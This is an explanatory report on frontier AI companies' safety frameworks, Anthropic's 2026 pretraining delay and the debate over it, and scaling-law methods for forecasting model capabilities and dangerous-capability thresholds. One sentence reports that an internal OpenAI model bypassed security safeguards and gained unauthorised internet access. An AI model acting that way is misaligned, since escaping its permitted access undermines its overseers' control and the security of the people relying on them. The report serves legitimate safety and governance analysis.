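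Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in those months. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace of progress itself, and version 3.1 specified the second. Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

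### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off. It argues that the danger comes from every advanced model, whoever builds it. If one careful company stopped while the others carried on, dangerous models would still arrive at about the same time, and the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that stopped would lose the revenue, staff and access to advanced models that it needs for safety research, and would have less influence over laws that might bind everyone. On this view, a promise to stop regardless of what others do could make the world less safe, and withdrawing it beforehand is more honest than breaking it in an emergency.

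Anthropic also believes that it improves the industry by taking part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for a company in the lead.

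RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the argument with rough numbers. Suppose the transition to very powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. If Anthropic stops, the chance is 60 per cent, but if it continues and has a 30 per cent chance of getting there first, the overall chance is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 per cent, so stopping looks like a mistake.

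The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and that takes ten points off both figures, the overall chance falls to 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56 per cent, and Anthropic should have stopped. With these numbers, the argument fails if the added haste lowers both figures by more than six points. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection, arguing that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its own standard of safety is still far too low to make that worthwhile.

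The charge that Anthropic broke its promise doesn't depend on who is right about the race. A promise to pause is useful only if a company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, which happens mainly because of competitors. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and knew that a pause would help them, but it promised to pause anyway and gained a reputation for caution as a result. Such a reputation can help a company recruit, since by Amodei's own account people chose their employer because of practices like these. Anthropic also presented the policy as an example for other companies to follow. If the company best known for the promise drops it because others might not pause, every other company can refuse to pause for the same reason.

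The charge is stronger because Anthropic gave up the promise to prepare for a problem that had not yet occurred. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Version 2 already had an exception for that problem in a footnote, which said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable protection and so endangered the world.

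Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and that it published the new text with its reasons. It changed the rule openly, which is better than ignoring it. Version 3 also requires the company to admit when its models pose a high absolute risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and few companies would volunteer that.

The critics have the stronger argument on one point, which is what Anthropic should do when it is unsure what its competitors are doing. Under version 2, Anthropic would hold back unless it had reason to think that another developer was being reckless. Under version 3, it need not hold back unless it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that its competitors are acting safely. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. In those cases the old policy required it to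 stop, and the new one lets it continue. The collective-action argument supports an exception for reckless rivals, but it does not justify going ahead when Anthropic is unsure.

The change may have few legal consequences. Anthropic covers specific requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so missing a Roadmap goal would probably not break that law. The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed, still requires the company to find a model's risks acceptable before proceeding.

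### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for the "Critical" level, and it promises to halt further development of any model that reaches it until it does.

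This conditional commitment can interrupt training, and the three companies' frameworks contain nothing firmer. But the "Critical" threshold is very high. In cybersecurity, it roughly means a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The commitment takes effect once a model has reached that threshold, so OpenAI could start a training run that it expected to produce a Critical model. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

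Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the September 2025 version, the company tests for early signs of these levels and recommends how well to secure the model's weights at each one. The main checkpoint comes before release, when the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also does this review before large-scale internal deployment. The first version, from May 2024, listed halting development as a possible response if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. It also listed extra tests as a possible response, so even then the company had not promised to stop.

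| Framework | Before training | During training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed condition | Public analysis of unusually risky internal models; any duty to delay depends on competitors | Public risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed condition | Halt at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Sufficient safeguards at "High" |
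| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No fixed condition | Early-warning tests; recommended security for the weights | Safety case, including for some internal deployment |

None of the three companies has to satisfy a fixed condition before it starts pretraining.

### The delay of November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both signalled that they wanted to slow down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies needed to slow capability growth so that safety work could keep up.

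On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. He wrote that, for the next generation, Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. If the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

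The delay was part of a larger set of measures. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work in recent months. It was now moving more than 100 others from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had also limited the internal use of one advanced model until it could do more tests. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse.

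Customers could still use all the company's existing models, including the two it had released on 9 November. The company also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". The next model may therefore arrive less than six weeks late.

Readers of the announcement immediately asked whether the delay was real. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for post-training, as it would between any two runs. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were fake. RogerDearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is a sacrifice whatever the training schedule had been. The transfers are good evidence that Anthropic changed its priorities, but weak evidence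 of when the run would otherwise have started. Anthropic announced the delay in the month when pretraining had been due to begin, and outsiders had no earlier published date to compare it with.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, to $106.45. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the company much harm. It does not show that they welcomed the delay, because a newly listed share can move that much for many reasons.

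The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in the group's model the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The group thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic continues its research during the delay and can use what it learns when the run starts.

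Amodei, who called the delay very substantial, was comparing it with the gap between competitors. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Lifland was judging the delay by how much it changes when dangerous AI arrives. A delay can use up much of a company's lead and hardly change that date.

Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment before the new model exists, which neither measure covers. More than 100 people working for six weeks amounts to over 11 years of one person's work. If that work prevents the theft of the weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. But Anthropic itself decides whether the progress is satisfactory, so a start in January will show only that the company was satisfied.

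Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic keeps this up while AI takes over more of the research, Lifland expects it to matter more than the delay to pretraining, because the wait recurs with every new frontier model. In the AI Futures Project's model, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

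In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei recommends for legislation, would delay it by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

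Olle Häggström thought the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's call for a slowdown was like braking to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85.

Lifland, too, wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. He argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot provide enough time. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing the race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because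 authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because delay would postpone great benefits. He also believes that companies can build powerful AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. A modest slowdown by American companies might provide enough time if the work takes a year or two, but six weeks would make almost no difference to work that takes a decade.

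Amodei's proposals for legislation would restore much of what Anthropic dropped in February and apply it to every company. He wants developers to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model, and he wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Anthropic's argument against being the only company to stop would not apply to such a law, at least among the companies it covered. Lifland supports both ideas. He expects officials and companies to argue over which runs are too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is still immature, but he would rather the government decide than the companies.

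## How is a model's capability forecast before training?

A government that could block dangerous training runs, as Amodei proposes, would need to estimate a model's capabilities before it is trained. A company that wants its safeguards ready in time needs an estimate too. Developers usually extrapolate from their own small training runs to predict the larger model's loss or test scores. Developers and outsiders can also compare existing models, extend the trend in new releases, or ask experts. Most of these methods predict a loss or a score, and forecasting danger from that takes several more steps.

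A hypothetical company has tested a new training recipe in pilot runs of 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP. It plans a full run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten thousand times the largest pilot, and wants to predict how well the finished model will answer 200 questions about breaking into computer networks.

### From compute to loss

The company starts by fitting a curve to the losses of its pilot runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual formula:

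L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the company used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets how far above the floor the small models are, and α sets how quickly the gap closes as compute grows. The company estimates E, A and α from the pilots, then substitutes the planned run's compute for C.

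Suppose the fit is L = 1.7 + 0.8·(C/10²¹)^(−0.1). Dividing C by 10²¹ only changes the units and keeps A, here 0.8, a convenient size. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the gap between the loss and its floor of 1.7 by about a fifth. The loss falls from 2.50 at 10²¹ FLOP to 2.20 at 10²³, and the curve predicts about 1.90 at 10²⁷.

The formula needs only total compute if the developer always splits that compute between weights and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. A longer formula has a separate term for each. The version researchers use most often, which appears in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), is L = E + a/P^ι + b/D^κ, where P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, ι and κ are fitted constants. Compute is about 6PD, so more weights mean fewer tokens for the same compute. With the best split, the longer formula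 reduces to the short one, with α = ικ/(ι + κ). Exponents of 0.2 for both weights and data give the 0.1 in the example. A developer needs the longer formula if it makes its model smaller than the best split would, to save money when customers use it.

Leaving out the loss floor makes forecasts for large models too optimistic. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a formula without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion weights, which overstates the typical probability of the right token by about 65 per cent. In the invented example, a curve with no floor that passes through the smallest and largest pilots predicts a loss of 1.71 at 10²⁷ FLOP. The original curve would need practically unlimited compute to reach that loss.

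The floor is also the hardest part to estimate, because none of the pilots comes near it. If the company sets E to 1.8 instead of 1.7 and adjusts A and α to match, the new curve stays within 0.004 of the old one across the whole range of the pilots but predicts 1.94 instead of 1.90 at 10²⁷. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem with real models. They fitted the law to several different samples of 128 small runs each, and the curves agreed near the data but gave widely varying estimates of the floor. A developer can check its fit by leaving out the largest pilots and predicting them, or by repeating runs with different random seeds, but neither check tests the curve's predictions beyond the largest pilot.

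The main cost of forecasting is the pilot runs, which need careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 34 million weights and varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. They could not find a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations, but they found an imprecise one with 64 and an accurate one with 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to their settings. This much tuning is affordable at small sizes because training one model with a billion weights costs as much as training 1,024 models with 34 million. Even so, experiments now cost developers more than the final training run does.

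The company can make this forecast before the full run begins and improve it later. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, a developer can generally estimate a model's final loss once training is about a third complete. Sometimes a developer can predict a model's loss from just one other model in its family and a curve borrowed from another family.

Bengio and colleagues note that the relation between scale and performance has held as models grew about a millionfold, but that it is a pattern in past results and could break down at untried scales. A model can also follow the pattern and still disappoint, as GPT-4.5 did. Its technical gains matched the scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it.

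### From loss to a test score

The two-step method adds a second curve, which converts the predicted loss into a score. It is usually S-shaped, because scores stay low while a test is too hard for the models, rise quickly once they begin to master it, and level off near the top:

score = 1/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which a model answers half the questions correctly, and k is the steepness of the curve. On a multiple-choice test, the curve has to start at the score a model would get by guessing.

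In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used models with up to 3 billion weights to forecast the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion. They fitted the second step, from loss to score, only to models whose scores had already begun to rise. For mixed training data, they predicted a separate loss for each kind of data, such as general text and code, and used a small neural network to combine these losses into a score.

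The invented company does not know where its S-curve rises. Suppose k is 20 and the company thinks L₀ could be either 2.0 or 1.9. The model learns the skill early if L₀ is 2.0 and late if it is 1.9.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Correct out of 200 if L₀ = 2.0 | Correct out of 200 if L₀ = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (largest pilot) | 2.20 | 3 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.10 | 23 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.02 | 82 | 17 |
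| 10²⁷ (planned run) | 1.90 | 176 (88%) | 99 (50%) |

The largest pilot model's result hardly helps to distinguish the two curves. If it answers one question correctly, the probability of that result was 12 per cent on the early curve and 29 per cent on the late one. So even with a perfect forecast of the loss, the score could still be either 50 or 88 per cent.

Errors in the loss forecast make this worse, because near the middle of the S-curve a one per cent error in the loss shifts the score by about nine percentage points. With the higher floor of 1.8, one forecast falls from 88 to 78 per cent and the other from 50 to 33 per cent.

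One remedy is to measure something that changes before the number of correct answers does. Marin, an open research project, describes its way of doing this on a page about one of its models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. On multiple-choice tests, Marin records the probability that a model gives to the right option. When a model has to write its answer, Marin measures how well it predicts a correct one. These measures improve smoothly even in models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP, which still score close to chance. Marin extrapolates the measures to larger models, then converts them into scores with an S-curve fitted to other developers' models. It also forecast the loss of its largest model from runs that used 300 times less compute, and published that forecast in advance.

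Borrowing the second curve is risky if the models learned from different data. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that models with the same loss have about the same abilities if their pretraining data is the same. If the company adds many security manuals to its data, it may need a new curve even if the loss doesn't change. Loss is also a poor guide to ability across model families. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that rankings of reasoning models by loss had a correlation of only 0.36 with their rankings by test score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rankings by measures based on examples of expert work had a correlation of 0.81. These measures also helped predict later scores during a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute.

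### From compute straight to a score

A developer can also leave out the loss and fit test scores directly to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, used this formula:

−ln Q = B·C^(−β)

Q is the score as a fraction, and B and β are constants fitted separately for each test. The formula sets no floor for −ln Q, because a perfect score makes it zero. Faulty questions can make a perfect score impossible, and the study also gives a version with a lower maximum score.

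Scores on multiple-choice tests must first be corrected for guessing, using Q = (q − g)/(1 − g), where q is the raw score and g is the score from guessing. For example, a raw score of 70 per cent on questions with four options becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, so −ln Q is 0.51. If β is 0.2, ten times as much compute reduces −ln Q to 0.32, which makes Q about 0.72 and the raw score about 79 per cent.

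Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. They fitted the formula to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict 12 test scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The formula extrapolated better than the two-step method, though the two-step curves often fitted the smaller runs more closely. The researchers attribute this to the two-step method carrying any error in the predicted loss over into the predicted score.

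But the method needs pilot scores that are clearly above chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance because the results were too noisy. Every pilot in the invented example scores below 2 per cent, so the company would have no usable scores to fit. This is a serious limitation for safety, because small models often lack the abilities that matter most. The training data also has to stay the same. When the researchers trained models on general web text alone, the models still improved on ordinary questions but did little better than chance on code and mathematics.

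The researchers also extended the formula to repeated attempts at programming problems. More attempts raised the chance of at least one success, especially for larger models. An attacker who can try a hundred times may therefore get much more from a model than its single-attempt score suggests.

### Learning from models that already exist

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the test scores of about 100 public models instead of training their own. They looked for patterns in the scores in three steps.

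1. **Find the underlying abilities.** Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The researchers used principal component analysis, a way of summarising many related scores with a few numbers. For 77 models and eight common tests, three numbers captured about 97 per cent of the variation. The first roughly measures general ability, the second reasoning and the third programming.
2. **Relate each ability to compute.** Within a family of models, ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute: S = θ·log₁₀C + ν. S is the ability, θ is how much a family gains from ten times as much compute, and ν is its starting level.
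3. **Relate the abilities to a harder test.** The formula is ln(Q/(1 − Q)) = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b. The weights w show how much each ability contributes to the score Q, and b is a constant.

The rate θ varies greatly between model families. Ten times as much compute raised general ability by 0.52 units in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in its older OPT family. To forecast the ability of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a company therefore has to know how well its own training recipe turns compute into ability.

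The approach takes little compute, and Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were often sufficient. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, on tasks that take several steps, from its scores on simpler tests and the results of weaker models. They had those scores because GPT-4 already existed. Before training, a company has to predict them too, which makes the forecast less certain.

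### Following the trend or asking people

An outsider who knows nothing about a company's plans can still extrapolate from the dates on which models came out. METR tracks the "time horizon" of leading models, which is the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. If H₀ is the horizon today and it doubles every d days, the horizon after t days is:

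H = H₀·2^(t/d)

The forecast depends heavily on which past years the forecaster includes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record but every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. A horizon of 10 hours would grow to about 36 hours in a year at the first rate and about 69 hours at the second. METR also had few tasks that the newest models could not do, which makes the longest horizons hard to measure.

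The same method works with broader measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single scale of ability. Models' scores on this scale rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation used no dates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict its general ability, then uses that ability to predict its score on a particular test.

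These forecasts suit the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies estimate when they will reach each level of risk. But the forecasts describe the best models available at a given date, so a company planning an unusually large training run has to judge how far above the trend its model will be.

Experts can consider factors that no formula covers, such as a new training technique or a shortage of chips. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. One survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI that speeds up AI research, and a later one, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, included questions on METR's time horizon. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found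 that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall in an earlier forecasting tournament with 169 participants, so a company has reason to ask both.

A survey of experts should ask for probabilities as well as best guesses. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A survey that collected only best guesses would miss that uncertainty.

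Experts often begin with a trend and adjust it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* starts from the long-run trend, which implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. It raises this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gives a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The range is wider above 24 hours than below it, which makes sense for a quantity that grows by doubling.

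| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Usable before the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss | Well-tuned pilots with the planned recipe | Training the pilots | Yes |
| Compute to loss to score | Pilots, and some models that can already pass part of the test | Training and testing | Yes, if such models exist |
| Compute to score | Pilots that score clearly above chance | Training and testing | Yes, for tests the pilots can partly pass |
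| Public models | Scores of at least 10 to 20 models, and the developer's own gain from compute | Testing | Yes, once the developer has estimated the new model's general ability |
| Release dates | Dates and scores of leading models | Very little | Yes, for the frontier as a whole |
| Experts | Precise questions and a panel | People's time | Yes |

### From a test score to a safety forecast

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are still behind the most advanced ones. A company that adopts it promises to use scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take its models past certain test scores. The company also promises to share these forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months and to keep its chief executive informed as its models approach a threshold.

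The company first needs a proxy, a safe and repeatable test that stands in for the dangerous ability. Nobody can directly measure whether a model would help someone release a pathogen, so the template suggests tests such as questions about laboratory protocols. For stronger evidence, it recommends tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do. If a model fails such a task despite a serious effort to make it succeed, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. This reasoning works only if models gain the easier skill first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that researchers do not yet know whether early signs will always precede dangerous abilities.

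Next, the company sets a threshold on the proxy. METR's template distinguishes two scores. The company is confident that a model scoring below the lower one lacks the dangerous ability, and it would expect the higher one from a model that has the ability. The gap between them is a safety buffer. The template leaves the numbers blank but calls for early thresholds well below the scores of human experts. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, experts scored 79 per cent.

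The company then has to allow for everything that can improve the score after pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer a way to estimate how large that allowance should be. Using thousands of models, they calculated, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only about 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this upper limit was 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Before post-training, models were already close to the limit on tests of knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and on following instructions. A test of knowledge about pathogens may therefore need only a small allowance, while a test of breaking into networks, which requires reasoning, probably needs a large one. They also found that the limit for mathematics kept rising over time, so an allowance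 based on last year's models may be too small.

A forecast also has to account for elicitation, which is how well the set-up around a model draws out its abilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, because the same model can score 33 per cent with a simple set-up and 62 per cent with a better one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) accounts for models that compute for longer when they answer by suggesting a rough measure of ability based on a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and of the compute used to answer.

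Suppose the invented company sets its threshold at 80 per cent. From its earlier models, it judges that post-training and good elicitation improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, so it reads its curves at 10²⁸ FLOP. The early curve gives 94 per cent and the late curve 69, so the model will pass the threshold only if the early curve is right.

The company thought the two curves equally likely before it tested its largest pilot, which answered one question correctly. The probability of that result is 0.12 on the early curve and 0.29 on the late curve, so the probability that the early curve is right falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.29), or about 30 per cent. If one of the two curves is right, this is also the probability that the model will pass the threshold. The company should adjust the figure for other possible errors, such as a wrong estimate of the floor or a different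 shape of curve.

A model can pass the threshold without being dangerous. Suppose experts judge that a model above the threshold has a 40 per cent chance of having the dangerous ability, and a model below it a 2 per cent chance. If the chance of passing is 30 per cent, the overall probability of the dangerous ability is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 13 per cent. The company could publish this forecast: "There is a 30 per cent chance that the finished model will score at least 80 per cent with strong elicitation, and a 13 per cent chance that it will be able to break into well-defended networks." Anyone could check the first part after training, but the second would be much harder to settle.

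The company can also work backwards to the figure needed for METR's template, the amount of training compute at which the model would pass the threshold. With the same allowance, this is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the early curve and 7.4 × 10²⁷ on the late one, about 300 times as much. The planned run lies between the two. Since the template requires adequate security before a company develops a model that reaches a dangerous level, the company would be wise to prepare for the lower figure.

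Before each increase in scale, the template also requires a written argument, approved by an outside reviewer, that the next model will stay below any dangerous level for which the company lacks safeguards. Once the company's models are close to the frontier, it must repeat its full assessment whenever a new model uses at least four times as much effective compute as the last one it assessed. Capability can still change a lot within that interval. On the early curve, going from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP raises the score from 41 to 61 per cent before any allowance.

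A forecast of 30 per cent is hard to act on, but the company could improve it by running another pilot of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute of the planned run. The pilot model should answer about 23 questions correctly if the early curve is accurate and about 4 if the late one is, so the result would probably show which curve is closer to the truth before the full run begins.

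## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Developers have predicted the loss of large models to within one per cent from training runs that used hundreds of times less compute. Forecasts of test scores typically miss by a few percentage points, and by much more on some tests. Hardly anyone has published a forecast of dangerous capabilities with a date and a probability, so there is almost no record to judge.

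The best evidence of accuracy comes from forecasts published before the result, because the forecaster can't adjust them afterwards or hide a failure. Most error figures in the research literature come from backtests, in which researchers set aside results they already have and try to predict them from the rest. A careful backtest is informative, but researchers can try several methods and report only the one that best fits the known results.

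### Loss

The best-known early forecast was of GPT-4's loss, or prediction error, on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. It fitted a scaling law to smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

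OpenAI described the forecast as highly accurate and published a chart with GPT-4 on the predicted curve, but it gave no error figure. It published the forecast and the result together, so readers have to trust that the forecast came first. The forecast succeeded partly because OpenAI had built its training methods to behave the same way at every scale, since tuning a run of that size by trial and error was impractical. A developer that changes its methods between the pilot runs and the full run has less reason to expect such a close match.

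Marin's advance forecast, mentioned in the previous section, came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss. The model, the largest in its series, had 25 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Training used 10²³ FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the forecast. This is the strongest single result on loss because the forecast was numerical and publicly recorded before the outcome.

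*Meta Models* (2026), an outside check on the same series, compared several ways of predicting the loss of the seven largest runs from 81 smaller ones. Marin's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average, equivalent to an error of about 1.8 per cent in the typical probability given to the right token. The standard formula, which has separate terms for weights and data, missed by 0.149 when fitted to the small runs, equivalent to about 16 per cent. A developer that fits the standard formula to its own small runs may therefore forecast much less accurately than Marin did.

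The most accurate method in *Meta Models* used a neural network to correct the standard formula, and its average error was half of Marin's. But this was a backtest on runs that had already finished. The error also grew as the method extrapolated further, from 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. Only one run reached 10²³ FLOP, so the larger error there could be due to chance.

Marin later tried the same thing, this time with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token (16 billion of 129 billion in this case). *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch and that the finished model had a lower loss. This is a forecasting error in the direction that matters for safety, because the model turned out better than its developers had predicted.

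Similar accuracy is possible outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data, then trained five larger ones with up to about 100 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at worst. Because the researchers fitted the law first, they could not have chosen the curve to suit the results.

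Very small pilots support shorter forecasts. In 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted their forecast to models of up to 34 million weights and successfully predicted results for models about eight times that size. At larger sizes, the forecast could reverse the ranking of two designs. The design that was worse at every tested size was predicted to eventually overtake the other if each had its own estimated loss floor, but not if they shared one.

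These percentages make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because most of a large model's loss is a floor that more compute can't remove. The invented company in the previous section expected a final loss of 1.90 with a floor of 1.70, so only 0.20 of the loss depended on compute. On its curve, a 1 per cent error in the loss is equivalent to misjudging the amount of compute by a factor of about two and a half, and a 0.2 per cent error is equivalent to misjudging it by about a fifth.

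Even so, loss forecasts as good as Marin's would be accurate enough for most safety purposes. Better ones would hardly help the invented company. On its S-curve, an error of 0.2 per cent in the loss changes the predicted score by less than two percentage points, whereas uncertainty about where the curve rises changed it by 38 points.

### Test scores

OpenAI also tried to forecast what GPT-4 would be able to do. It predicted performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it registered these predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

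The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and predicted the average logarithm of the success rate in each group. It called its predictions very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one it charted, and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report again contains no error figures.

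OpenAI's forecast was accurate, but it covered only problems that smaller models could already solve at least occasionally. A new dangerous ability would be more like the 15 problems that OpenAI excluded.

GPT-4 also reversed a trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so a simple extrapolation would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

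In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

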